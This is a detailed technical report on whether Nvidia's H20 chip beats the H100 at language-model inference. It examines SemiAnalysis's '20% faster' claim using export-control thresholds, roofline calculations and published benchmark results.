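# Does the Nvidia H20 outperform the H100 at inference? The SemiAnalysis claim and the dispute over it

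## What exactly was claimed, and where does the 20% figure come from?

The H20 is a data-center AI chip that Nvidia designed in 2023 for customers in China. US export rules had closed the Chinese market to the H100, then Nvidia's standard chip for training and running large AI models. The H20 is a cut-down version of the H100, with about a seventh of the computing power but more memory, which is also faster. In November 2023, the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that the H20 was more than 20% faster than the H100 at running large language models. In 2025, people who wanted the US government to ban H20 sales to China cited the figure to support their case.

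"Faster" can mean more than one thing here, so some vocabulary is needed first. Inference means running a trained model to produce output, as opposed to training it. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each often a word or part of one, and it handles a request in two stages. During prefill it processes the whole prompt in parallel. During decode it writes its answer one token at a time. Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, call decode the dominant stage in production. They also class it as bound by memory bandwidth, which is how much data a chip can move between its memory and its processors each second. (Hopper is Nvidia's name for the generation of chips to which both the H100 and the H20 belong.)

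This memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor, inside the same package. It holds the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training. It also holds the KV cache, the intermediate results for earlier tokens, which the model rereads for each new token. In *Ban the H20*, a March 2025 guest essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Somala points out that this cache grows with the length of the text and can become larger than the weights. Operators usually decode many requests at once, and the number of requests is called the batch size. Each request needs its own cache, so a chip's memory capacity limits the batch size.

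An operator therefore cares about both the delay between tokens that a single user sees and the total number of tokens per second that the chip generates for the whole batch. A chip can be better than another on one measure and worse on the other, so "20% faster" is ambiguous unless the speaker specifies the measure.

### The two chips on paper

| | H20 | H100 SXM | H100 NVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB | 94 GB |
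| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 3.9 TB/s |
| 16-bit operations per second | 148 trillion | about 989 trillion | about 835 trillion |
| 8-bit operations per second | 296 trillion | about 1,979 trillion | about 1,671 trillion |
| Link to other chips (NVLink) | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 600 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 400 W | 700 W | 400 W |

The H100 columns follow Nvidia's product page, except that the table gives plain ("dense") calculating speeds. Nvidia advertises speeds twice as high because it assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips half of the numbers in a matrix. Siavashi and colleagues make the same conversion for the NVL, from 1,671 trillion 16-bit operations per second to 835.

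Nvidia appears not to have published a datasheet for the H20. User 12150073 asked for one in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?* and was told to try the sales team. The H20 figures come from the trade press, for instance TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*. They agree with one another, but perhaps only because they come from the same leak.

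Any advantage the H20 gets from its memory depends a good deal on which H100 it is compared with. People who write "the H100" nearly always mean the SXM version, which goes into servers of four or eight chips. The H20 has 19% more memory bandwidth and 20% more memory than that version. The H100 NVL, a plug-in card, has better memory than the SXM, so the H20 has less than 3% more bandwidth and only 2 GB more memory than the NVL. The NVL still calculates more than five times as fast as the H20.

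### Why Nvidia built it this way

The H20 has a weak processor and strong memory because of how the US government wrote its export limits. Somala recounts that the first thresholds covered computing power and the bandwidth of the links between chips. Nvidia got around them with the H800, an H100 with slower links. On October 17, 2023, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule that closed that route with limits based on two measures of the processor itself.

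Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, work both out for the H100:

- TPP: 1,978.9 × 8 = 15,831
- Performance density: 15,831 / 814 mm² = 19.4

The same calculation for the H20 gives a TPP of 296 × 8 = 2,368. The 16-bit figures give the same result (148 × 16 = 2,368), since these chips do half as many operations per second when the numbers are twice as long. These calculations use advertised peak speeds. Patel and colleagues add that the best achievable rate on a real H100 is more than 25% below the advertised 1,979 trillion operations per second.

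The Bureau of Industry and Security then drew two tiers for data-center chips:

- The upper tier takes in any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
- The lower tier takes in chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and also chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The H100's TPP is more than three times the threshold for the upper tier. The H20 falls just outside both tiers, with a TPP of 2,368, which is 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold. The Chinese outlet Hard AI reported its performance density as 2.9, against a limit of 3.2. Dividing 2,368 by the H100's area of 814 square millimeters gives the same figure, which suggests that Nvidia kept the same piece of silicon and disabled part of it. If so, the density limit alone would have allowed a TPP of about 2,600,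 and Nvidia designed the chip to stay under 2,400.

Neither measure involves memory, so Nvidia could attach as much fast memory as it liked. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that chips below its earlier limits "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", and training depends heavily on computing power.

### What SemiAnalysis wrote

On November 9, 2023, about three weeks after the government announced the rule, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) revealed the H20 and two smaller chips, the L20 and L2. It described one of the three as "over 20% faster than the H100" in large language model (LLM) inference. The headline identifies that chip as the H20, with the words "H20 Faster Than H100".

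They also said the chip was more like a product Nvidia would launch early the next year than like the H100. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Preps More Hopper AI GPUs For Chinese Market* took this to be the H200, which pairs the H100's processor with more and better memory. The comparison is only a hint that SemiAnalysis had memory in mind when it called the H20 faster.

At that point Nvidia had product samples, and SemiAnalysis expected mass production within a month, but it came later, in the second quarter of 2024 according to TweakTown. Patel and colleagues promised to "discuss performance in more detail", but only paying subscribers got that discussion. The free part of the article gives the 20% figure without support. It doesn't specify the model, the batch size or the numerical precision (for example, whether each weight took up 8 or 16 bits). It also doesn't indicate whether the figure concerned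 one user's waiting time or a chip's total output, or whether anybody had run a model on an H20.

SemiAnalysis returned to the subject at least twice, in weaker terms. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, January 31, 2025) said that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had "enjoyed more efficiencies for inference workloads with the H20", and attributed this to the chip having more memory bandwidth and capacity than the H100. It gave no figure, but the remark concerns a company that serves real models.

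On September 8, 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) described the H20 as a capable chip with more memory than the H100 and far less computing power. It said that more memory helps inference and called the H20 "good at inference". The free part of the report doesn't mention the 20% figure or say that the H20 beats the H100. The omission may not be a retraction, since the report was about Huawei. But anyone citing SemiAnalysis for the number still has to rely on one sentence from 2023.

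### Where the number may come from

Hard AI's item from the same days in November 2023 may show some of what was behind the paywall. It credits the analyst Dylan Patel with an "LLM performance comparison model". In that model's results, the H20's peak output in tokens per second was 20% higher than the H100's at a moderate batch size, and the delay between tokens was 25% lower at a low batch size. The item attributes this to Meta's Llama 70B model, with 8-bit weights, running effectively on one H20 instead of two H100s.

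This is a weak source. The English version is a translation that the crypto exchange Binance reposted, and it misspells Patel's name as "Petal" and "Peta". It also gets at least one calculation wrong, putting the H20 at close to half of the H100's performance in large multi-chip systems when its assumptions work out to about 36%. But the two results are specific, and if the translator got the word "model" right, it would mean that SemiAnalysis calculated the figures.

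Llama's 70 billion weights fill 70 GB at one byte each. That leaves 10 GB for all users' KV caches on an H100 SXM and 26 GB on an H20. Splitting the model over two H100s is a natural choice, and the H20 could well come out ahead of the pair in output per chip. The delay between tokens is harder to explain this way. Two H100s have a combined bandwidth of 6.7 TB/s, so if each reads its half of the weights at the same time, the pair should produce the next token sooner than one H20, unless communication between the two cancels the gain.

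A simpler possible source is the ratio of the H20's memory bandwidth to that of the H100 SXM, which is 4.0 TB/s to 3.35 TB/s, or 1.19. If decoding speed simply followed bandwidth, the H20 would generate about 19% more tokens per second, which is close to the headline claim. SemiAnalysis may have rounded this ratio up, but this is an inference, and nothing in the free text confirms it. Patel and colleagues wrote "over 20%", and the ratio of memory capacity (96 GB to 80 GB, or exactly 1.20) fits that slightly better. Bandwidth alone also doesn't explain Hard AI's other figure, a 25% shorter delay between tokens, because it would shorten the delay by only 16%.

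The 20% figure looks like an estimate from the specifications of a chip that was not yet in mass production. It could also have come from a quick test on one of Nvidia's samples, but there is no evidence of one.

### How others repeated it

The claim's weak hedges soon disappeared. Within days, Fierce Electronics' *Nvidia skirts latest US export rules* described the analysts as "finding" that one of the new chips was 20% faster than the H100, which makes the number sound like a test result. Wccftech copied SemiAnalysis's sentence word for word.

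Somala makes a narrower claim in a ChinaTalk essay in favor of restricting the H20, writing that the chip is superior "for particular inference workloads", with 20% higher peak tokens per second and 25% lower latency between tokens "at low batch sizes". The essay has no visible source for these two figures, but Hard AI attributed the same two to Patel sixteen months earlier. Both texts also round the H100's bandwidth to 3.4 TB/s from Nvidia's 3.35. The figures in both most likely come from the paid part of the 2023 article, directly or through intermediaries. However, Hard AI ties the 20% to a moderate batch size and only the 25% to a low one, while Somala's sentence reads as though low batch sizes applied to both.

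The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, dropped the conditions altogether in April 2025. In its call for the government to stop H20 shipments, IFP states twice that the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference. In a footnote to each statement, it gives the figure as "~20%", concedes that the H100 is much better for the initial training of models, and cites only the SemiAnalysis article of November 2023. IFP cites Somala's essay elsewhere for the number of H20s that Nvidia had produced, but leaves out the essay's qualifications about speed.

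IFP also used the 20% figure in a comparison with Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C. An appendix on whether Chinese buyers could find a substitute puts the 910C at around 60% of the H100's inference performance and adds that the H100 is "itself slower than H20 chips". This ranking combines figures from two sources. Somala traces the 60% to DeepSeek's work on optimizing the Huawei chip, while the 20% comes from SemiAnalysis, which didn't specify the workload in the free part of its text. The two figures can be combined only if they describe the same kind of workload.

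## Why could a chip with a seventh of the computing power write text faster, and when does it stop?

The answer depends on how much calculating a chip has to do for each byte it reads. A chip reads from memory and calculates at the same time, so the slower of the two jobs sets the pace. The roofline model puts this into a formula:

*Time for a step = the larger of (bytes read / memory bandwidth) and (operations / calculating speed)*

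A step is memory-bound if the reading takes longer and compute-bound if the calculating does. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, define arithmetic intensity as the number of operations per byte read. Each chip has a ridge point, the intensity at which reading and calculating take equally long. It equals the chip's calculating speed divided by its bandwidth. With 16-bit numbers:

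- H20: 148 / 4.0 = 37 operations per byte
- H100: 989 / 3.35 = 295 operations per byte

With 8-bit numbers the ridge points double to 74 and 591.

In 16-bit, when the work needs fewer than 37 operations per byte read from memory, memory bandwidth limits both chips, and the H20 is 19% faster. Above 295, computing power limits both, and the H100 is 6.7 times faster. Between those points, computing power limits the H20 while memory bandwidth still limits the H100. The H20 loses its lead at about 44 operations per byte (its 148 teraflops divided by the H100's 3.35 terabytes per second), or about 88 in 8-bit.

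### A worked example with a 70-billion-parameter model

The following idealised calculation assumes that both chips reach their advertised speeds and that nothing else takes any time. The model is dense, meaning that it uses all its weights for every token, and it has 70 billion weights stored in 8 bits each.

At each decoding step the chip reads 70 GB of weights once, however many requests are in the batch. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per request, so the step needs 140 billion operations times the batch size. Counting only the weights, a step takes this long:

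| Batch size | H20 | H100 | Faster chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 ms | 20.9 ms | H20, by 19% |
| 37 | 17.5 ms | 20.9 ms | H20, by 19% |
| 44 | 20.8 ms | 20.9 ms | about equal |
| 100 | 47.3 ms | 20.9 ms | H100, 2.3 times |
| 295 | 139.5 ms | 20.9 ms | H100, 6.7 times |

Up to a batch of 37, extra requests don't lengthen the H20's step. After that, each one does, and total output stays at about 2,100 tokens per second. The H100 can add requests without lengthening its step until the batch reaches 295, when it produces about 14,100 tokens per second. On this calculation, an operator who can fill large batches would therefore much prefer the H100.

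Many recent large models are mixture-of-experts models rather than dense ones. They divide most of their weights into "experts" and send each token to only a few of them. *MegaScale-Infer* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Mixtral 8x22B, which uses two of its eight experts for each token. A batch of 156 requests is enough to keep Nvidia's older A100 fully busy on a dense model, but it gives each Mixtral expert only 39 tokens on average. The chip still has to read all eight experts, so it uses a quarter of its computing power.

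This helps the H20, because the expert weights stay memory-bound up to much larger batches. *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company StepFun, divides the threshold for a dense model by the fraction of experts in use. With the paper's example fraction of 9/256, which is close to that of DeepSeek's V3 model, the batch size at which the H20 loses its lead rises from 44 to about 1,250. But large operators do reach such batch sizes by pooling requests from many chips. StepFun's own system sends 2,048 requests through the experts at a time.

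### What the cache changes

Batching lets many requests share each read of the weights, but each request has its own KV cache, which must be read separately. In Llama-3-70B, Meta's dense model, the cache takes about 0.16 MB per token in 8-bit, so a request with 32,768 tokens of context has a cache of 5.4 GB.

Reading the cache is memory-bound on both chips. Within each layer of the model, the chip works through the cache and the weights one after the other, so the two times add up. Once the batch exceeds 37, the H20's time is proportional to the batch size, B. For a single chip's worth of bandwidth and computing power, the totals are:

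- H20: 0.47 × B ms for the weights, plus 1.34 × B ms for the cache
- H100: 20.9 ms for the weights, plus 1.60 × B ms for the cache

The H20 and H100 are equally fast at about 100 simultaneous requests. One chip could not hold the caches for that many, but splitting the work across eight chips divides all these times by eight, so the crossover stays at the same number of requests. An eight-chip H100 server has 640 GB of memory, which leaves room for about 106 requests of this length after the weights are loaded, so the server is nearly full when it catches up with the H20. An eight-chip H20 server has room for about 130.

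The crossover depends on the assumption that a chip can't do the weights' arithmetic while it reads the cache. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula that totals the reading time and the calculating time in a step and takes the larger. By that formula, the H20 would keep its 19% lead in this example at any batch size. Real software probably falls between these two assumptions.

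Memory capacity matters more as contexts get longer. At 131,072 tokens, the H20 server can hold 32 requests and the H100 server 26. Both batches are small enough to keep the weights memory-bound, and the H20 server produces 22% more tokens in total. The delay between tokens is almost the same, since an H20 reads its whole memory in 24.0 ms and an H100 in 23.9 ms, but the H20's memory holds a fifth more data. This is another way to arrive at "over 20%", although nothing shows that SemiAnalysis calculated its figure this way.

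The effect is larger still when a model barely fits. The 70 GB of weights leave room for 14 requests of 4,096 tokens on one H100 and 38 on one H20. The H20 would then produce about 1,560 tokens per second and the H100 about 590. But an operator can split the model over two H100s, which together have room for 134 such requests and would produce about 2,800 tokens per second each. Comparing single chips can therefore make the H20 look much better than it would in a sensible deployment.

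Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering, suit the H20 for much the same reasons. They spend most of their time in decode, and their context grows as they write, so fewer requests fit in memory and batches stay small. Somala uses this to argue for restrictions, and adds that chips typically use only about 10% of their computing power while generating tokens. Ten percent of the H100's 16-bit speed is 99 trillion operations per second, which is within the H20's 148 trillion. But the 10% figure is only an average, and some parts of a step need far more.

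Neither chip reaches its advertised bandwidth in practice. *RPU* (2026) found that the H100 used only 32% of its peak memory bandwidth when several chips decoded together, partly because each of many small calculations takes a fixed time to start. Faster memory doesn't shorten such delays. Davies and colleagues assume that chips sharing a model have to synchronise three times per layer, or 240 times per token for Llama-3-70B's 80 layers. If each synchronisation took 5 microseconds, this would add 1.2 ms to every token on either server and reduce the H20's lead at batch size 1 from 19% to about 13%.

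### Prefill

The H20's disadvantage is clearest during prefill, the stage before the first token appears. The chip applies each weight to all the prompt's tokens at once, so a prompt of 37 tokens keeps an H20's processor as busy as a batch of 37 requests would. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026) reports that an A100 used less than 1% of its memory bandwidth during prefill with prompts of about 16,000 tokens, which shows how little memory speed matters at this stage.

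Running a prompt of 32,768 tokens through the weights of the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 4.6 quadrillion operations. That takes an eight-chip H20 server at least 1.9 seconds and an H100 server 0.3 seconds. The attention calculations, which compare the prompt's tokens with one another, would widen the gap.

The H20 can make up the lost 1.65 seconds if the answer is long enough. With a single request on the server, it saves about 0.46 ms per output token, so it needs roughly 3,600 output tokens, or one for every nine in the prompt. A reasoning model working on a short question easily exceeds that ratio, but a model summarising a long report in a few paragraphs falls short of it, so its user waits longer on the H20 for both the first word and the full answer.

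Operators can avoid some prefill by keeping the cache from earlier turns of a conversation, so that the chip processes only the new part of the prompt. Siavashi and colleagues found that prefill resembled decode when almost the whole prompt was already in the cache. This should reduce the H20's disadvantage in long chats and in agents that repeatedly reuse the same context.

### DeepSeek's attention design

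The worked example relied on the cache needing little computation once the chip had read it, which is true of Llama but not of DeepSeek's models.

Attention is the part of the model that compares the new token with earlier ones. It has many "heads", each of which makes its own comparison. In the older multi-head design, each head has its own stored data, and the chip does about one operation per byte in 16-bit. Llama-3-70B uses grouped-query attention (GQA), in which eight heads share the same stored data, so the chip does about eight operations per byte. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (Zadouri, Strauss and Dao, 2025) puts the number of operations per byte for GQA at roughly the number of heads in a group.

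Multi-head latent attention (MLA), DeepSeek's design, goes much further. It stores one compressed list of 576 numbers per token and layer, and all 128 heads share it. Of these numbers, 512 serve twice, first to work out how relevant the earlier token is and then to supply its content. The other 64 encode the token's position and serve only once. Meng and Pan (2026), in *GQLA*, calculate the intensity from these figures:

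*128 × (2 × 512 + 64) / (512 + 64) = 242 operations per byte*

*NVFP4-MLA* (2026) compares this design with a GQA layout with eight groups. MLA does 4.25 times as many operations on a cache 3.56 times smaller, so its intensity is about 15 times higher.

The attention step performs 242 operations per byte, far above the H20's ridge point of 37 but below the H100's 295. Memory speed therefore limits the H100 at this step, while calculation speed limits the H20, and the H100 is about 5.5 times faster. Meng and Pan found the same ratio when they tested the step on its own on an H800, which calculates as fast as an H100, and an H20-3e, a version of the H20 with faster memory.

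The H100 is only just memory-bound here. DeepSeek (2025), in a technical note on its attention software, reports that the H800 slows under load to about 865 trillion operations per second. That lowers its ridge point to about 258, and DeepSeek treats the step as compute-bound even on that chip. This doesn't help the H20, which has far less computing power to begin with.

StepFun turned the same reasoning into an argument about cost. Its paper gives 8-bit intensities of 512 for DeepSeek's attention, 32 for the GQA of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and 128 for StepFun's own design, against ridge points of 74 for the H20 and 591 for the H800. It then assumes rental prices of $0.80 an hour for an H20 and $2 for an H800, with both chips running at peak speed. The theoretical cost of attention per million output tokens is:

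| Model and context length | H20 | H800 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, 8K tokens | $0.054 | $0.135 |
| Qwen3-235B, 32K tokens | $0.185 | $0.527 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 8K tokens | $0.128 | $0.054 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 32K tokens | $0.460 | $0.197 |

The better chip differs between two leading Chinese models. StepFun was promoting a model designed to run cheaply on either chip, but the point about DeepSeek doesn't depend on that model.

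Somala's ChinaTalk essay concedes that MLA makes tasks with short and medium contexts more compute-bound, which favors chips like the H100, but says that tasks with a long enough context remain memory-bound even with MLA. This is wrong for the attention step on an H20. As StepFun points out, neither context length nor batch size changes attention's intensity, because a longer context adds operations and bytes in the same proportion. In the table, DeepSeek-V3's attention costs about 2.3 times as much on the H20 as on the H800 at 32K tokens, nearly the same ratio as at 8K. Long contexts can still keep batches small, in which case reading the weights stays memory-bound, but attention takes up a growing share of the time as the context lengthens.

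This is also hard to reconcile with Patel and colleagues' remark, in the same passage as their praise for MLA, that DeepSeek gained efficiency from the H20's memory. The extra bandwidth would not have sped up DeepSeek's attention, though they may have meant the expert weights or the room for more requests.

Some common ways to speed up decoding reduce the H20's lead on other models too. If a model drafts two tokens per step, the chip does twice as many operations on the same data. In the 70-billion-parameter example, that would lower the weights-only crossover from 44 requests to 22. Storing numbers in 4 bits while calculating in 8 has a similar effect.

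### A cost that the roofline leaves out

StepFun also timed attention layers, and the H20 was slower than the H800 even on Qwen3's GQA, where it should be faster according to the roofline model. At 8K tokens, a layer took 812 microseconds on the H20 and 382 on the H800.

Part of the explanation may be how these chips multiply matrices. Siavashi and colleagues note that Hopper chips process 16-bit matrices in blocks of 64 rows and do the full work even when most rows are empty. In Qwen3, 16 heads share each piece of stored data, so they may fill only 16 of a block's 64 rows. The chip would then do 64 operations per byte instead of 16. The H100 has computing power to spare for this, but the H20 falls behind at 44 operations per byte.

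Meng and Pan's tests fit this explanation. When they simulated splitting MLA's 128 heads over eight chips, each chip had 16 heads and an eighth of the arithmetic, yet the H20-3e ran only twice as fast, as expected if 16 rows take as long as 64. With different software, written by Tencent, the H20-3e beat the H800 by 35% on GQA, not far from the 43% expected from its bandwidth. The H20 thus seems to need software that wastes little arithmetic to achieve its theoretical lead.

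### Using different chips for different stages

An operator can split a request between two kinds of chip, with one group of servers doing the prefill and sending the finished cache to another group for decode. *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) describes an earlier system, Splitwise, that used H100s for prefill and A100s for decode. Nvidia has since announced Rubin CPX, a prefill chip with cheaper memory. In such a system, the H20 could do only decode, which it is good at.

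*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, estimates how much this matters. The researchers timed a trillion-parameter model on real chips and used the results to calculate the output of whole clusters. Prompts averaged about 27,000 tokens and answers had 1,024, far fewer than one answer token for every nine prompt tokens. For 96 H20s in 12 groups of eight, the best plan put nine groups on prefill, the work that suits the H20 least, and three on decode.

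Replacing 32 of the H20s with H200s and sending the longer prompts to the H200s raised throughput by 54%. Because H200s cost more, the gain at equal cost was about 15%. Sending *all* the prompts to the H200s raised throughput by only 16% before adjusting for cost, because the H200s became the bottleneck while the H20s had spare capacity.

The servers also have to move the cache between groups. Moonshot's model has an unusually small cache, and the H200s sent out only about 13 gigabits per second in total. A more conventional model, MiniMax-M2.5, produces about 60 gigabits of cache per second on a single eight-chip server with 32K-token prompts, so both groups would need to share a very fast network.

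Running prefill and decode on separate chips solves the prefill problem only for a buyer who also has chips with plenty of computing power. It doesn't help with MLA, which requires heavy arithmetic during decode. To address that, an operator would have to change the model, as Meng and Pan did when they converted a DeepSeek model so that it could also run with GQA, which suits the H20 better.

Zhu and colleagues, at ByteDance, divide the work within decode as well. They run attention on H20s and the experts on the L40S, a cheaper Nvidia chip with more computing power than the H20 but much slower memory. By their prices, an H20 provides 3.4 times as much memory bandwidth per dollar as an H800, while an H800 provides 2.3 times as much computing power per dollar. However, they assume the model uses GQA, and if it used MLA, attention would be the wrong part to give to the H20.

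## What do measurements show?

Hardly anyone has published a side-by-side test of the H20 and the H100. The closest to a check on SemiAnalysis's 20% estimate is a Chinese comparison that ran Llama2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, on one chip of each kind. *Performance Analysis of NVIDIA H20 and L20 AI Inference Chips*, from Architects' Tech Alliance, reports that the test used 16-bit numbers, a batch size of 16 and three combinations of prompt and answer length. On average, the H20 was 1.1 times as fast as the H100 and 1.8 times as fast as the A100. It was slower than both in prefill and faster than both in decode.

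This is roughly what the roofline model predicts for a batch of 16: decoding up to 19% faster, less the time lost in prefill.

But the result is weakly sourced. The article is a repost of an original that is hard to trace, and it omits the software and the exact prompt lengths. It may not describe a real test, since the author first attributes the H20's lead to "theoretical calculations" and mentions benchmarks only afterward. The two averages also imply that the H100 was 1.64 times as fast as the A100, which is the ratio of their advertised bandwidths. Measured speeds rarely match specifications that closely, although with such rounded figures the match could be a coincidence.

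### Why 19% more bandwidth may not give 19% more speed

Josef Chen's *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tests how closely decoding speed follows bandwidth. Chen timed three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia chips, using 16-bit weights, PyTorch, one request at a time and contexts of 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. Chen did not test the H20. With Qwen-2.5-7B and the shortest context, the H100 reached only 27% of its peak bandwidth, while the L4, a much slower chip with 0.3 TB/s of bandwidth, reached about 81%.

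One reason is the time the computer's main processor takes to launch each small calculation. A slow chip is still reading memory when the next launch arrives, but a fast chip finishes reading and has to wait for it. Chen tested this with CUDA Graphs, an Nvidia feature that records the whole sequence of calculations and launches it at once. It made the H100 26% faster and the L4 only 3% faster. The H100's time per step fell from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds, still about three times the 4 milliseconds it would need to read the data at full speed, so launch time explains only part of the gap.

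If the H100 in this test had the H20's bandwidth and nothing else changed, the 4 milliseconds of reading would shrink to about 3.4, and the whole step from 14.8 milliseconds to 14.2. The 19% increase in bandwidth would increase speed by less than 5%.

That is a pessimistic assumption, because some of the remaining time may also depend on memory. Chen's results for the A100 and H100 give a rough idea of how much. The H100 has 64% more bandwidth than the A100, and it was between 20% and 63% faster across the 12 combinations of model and context. With the longest context it was always at least 59% faster, so it got most of the benefit of its extra bandwidth even though neither chip came near its peak. However, the H100 also calculates about three times as fast as the A100, which may have contributed to its lead, and the H20 has no such advantage over the H100.

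The H20's lead shrinks further when a model needs many chips, because the chips spend time communicating. Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, measured a delay of about 33 microseconds each time the chips in a cluster of 16 H20s synchronised. A model like DeepSeek-V3.2 needs 122 synchronisations per token when all 16 chips share every layer, which adds up to 4.0 milliseconds. Liu calculates that each token takes at least 4.9 milliseconds for a single request, of which reading the weights takes 0.6. With memory as slow as the H100's, each token would take about 0.1 milliseconds, or 2%, longer.

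The H20 seems to come fairly close to its specifications. Liu measured 81% of its advertised bandwidth in a simple copying test and 89% of its advertised 8-bit calculating speed. The copying test used a fallback tool, and Liu plans to repeat it with Nvidia's own tool.

Specifications also predict little about speed at batch size 1, as a comparison with a far stronger chip shows. In *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), LMSYS, a research organisation linked to the open-source serving software SGLang, describes running the 1.6-trillion-parameter model on eight H20s. These were a newer version of the H20 with 141 GB of memory, and the system used software that drafts several tokens at a time. It produced up to 271 tokens per second, against a reported 384 on Nvidia's B300. The B300 was 1.42 times as fast, with 1.67 times the memory bandwidth and about 46 times the peak computing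 power at the precisions used.

### What better memory did for the H200

The H200 allows a partial check because it has the H100's processor with 141 GB of memory at 4.8 TB/s, or 76% more capacity and 43% more bandwidth. InferenceX, a benchmark site that SemiAnalysis runs, compares the two on Llama 3.3 70B. SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B — H100 vs H200*, in a copy from May 2026, gives the total throughput per chip at two speeds for the individual user:

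| Speed for each user | H100 | H200 | H200's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 tokens per second | 1,848 tokens per second | 3,310 | 79% |
| 58 tokens per second | 1,171 tokens per second | 2,516 | 115% |

The H200's lead is much larger than its bandwidth advantage, probably because its greater memory capacity leaves more room for caches and so allows larger batches. This supports the idea that better memory can raise output by more than the bandwidth ratio. But the H20 has only 20% more memory than the H100 and far less computing power.

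InferenceX appears never to have included the H20, but its H100 results still allow an estimate of the H20's best possible performance. The default workload for Llama 3.3 70B seems to be 8-bit, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, as in SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B · Chip comparison* of the H200 with an AMD chip. In that case, the throughput figures must count both prompt and output tokens. If they counted only output, the H100 would have to process almost 15,000 prompt tokens per second, which would require more than its peak computing power.

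Each token, read or written, takes about 140 billion operations. At the 89% of peak speed that Liu measured, an H20 could process at most 1,880 tokens per second. That is 2% more than the H100 achieved at the lower user speed, so the H20 could not lead by 20% at that user speed. At 58 tokens per second per user, a 20% lead is arithmetically possible, but the H20 would have to run at about two thirds of its peak computing power throughout.

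### H100s and H20s in one cluster

*Efficient Heterogeneous Large Language Model Decoding with Model-Attention Disaggregation* (2024), by Chen, Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University and ByteDance, describes Lamina, a system that uses both chips in one cluster. It stores the KV cache and runs attention on H20s, while H100s do the rest of the decoding. In a test of attention alone on LLaMA3-70B in 16-bit, both chips used over 70% of their bandwidth even at a batch size of 20. This is some of the best evidence that the H20's memory advantage is real for attention. StepFun's finding that the H20 was slower than the H800 on Qwen3's attention seems to conflict with this, but Qwen3 does twice as many operations per byte as LLaMA3-70B, and the software may also have differed.

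The researchers then compared Lamina with vLLM, a widely used serving program, running on H100s alone. For the two larger of three Llama models, Lamina used two H100s and four H20s, at an estimated 8% lower cost than the four H100s vLLM used. Prompt and answer lengths came from four production records, in which prompts averaged about 1,200 to 12,000 tokens and answers 28 to 343. Both systems handled only decoding. Across all three models, Lamina produced 16% to 90% more tokens per second, mainly because it could fit batches 2.4 times as large on average, but each user waited longer between tokens.

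The test shows that H20s can be a better buy than *additional* H100s, but the researchers didn't test a server with only H20s.

### DeepSeek on H20s in production

Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company, runs DeepSeek-R1 on H20s at large scale. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a setup with eight chips for prefill and 16 for decode, running SGLang 0.5.2 with mostly 8-bit arithmetic. The tests used prompts of 4,096 tokens and answers of 1,536. They did not include an H100 or H800, so the best available comparisons are two separate deployments of DeepSeek's models. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) cites DeepSeek's own results on H800s, and LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) covers a cluster of 96 H100s.

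| Operator and chip | Prompt length | Prefill, tokens per second per chip | Decode, tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Group, H20 | 4,096 | about 2,060 | about 710 |
| DeepSeek, H800 | production traffic | 4,026, excluding cached tokens | 1,850 |
| LMSYS, H100 | 2,000 | about 6,540 | about 2,790 |

The H800 decoded 2.6 times as fast as the H20, and the H100 decoded 3.9 times as fast. Neither ratio reflects the chips alone, because the H100 had shorter prompts, which reduce the attention work, and the operators used different software and limits on delay. Still, the gaps are far too large for the H20 to be 20% faster in this kind of service.

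They are also smaller than the sevenfold gap in computing power, even in prefill, because a slower processor is easier to keep busy. DeepSeek's model uses 37 billion weights per token, so each token takes about 74 billion operations before attention. By that count, Ant's H20s ran at 52% of their peak speed during prefill, the H100s at 24% and DeepSeek's H800s at 15%.

Ant's results also show the H20 running out of computing power as batches grow. It produced 423 tokens per second with a batch of 12 requests per chip, 675 with 32, and only 714 with 48. Drafting more tokens per step raised output from 43 to 52 tokens per second at batch size 1, because the chip had computing power to spare, but cut it from 675 to 554 at batch size 32. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the chip becoming compute-bound.

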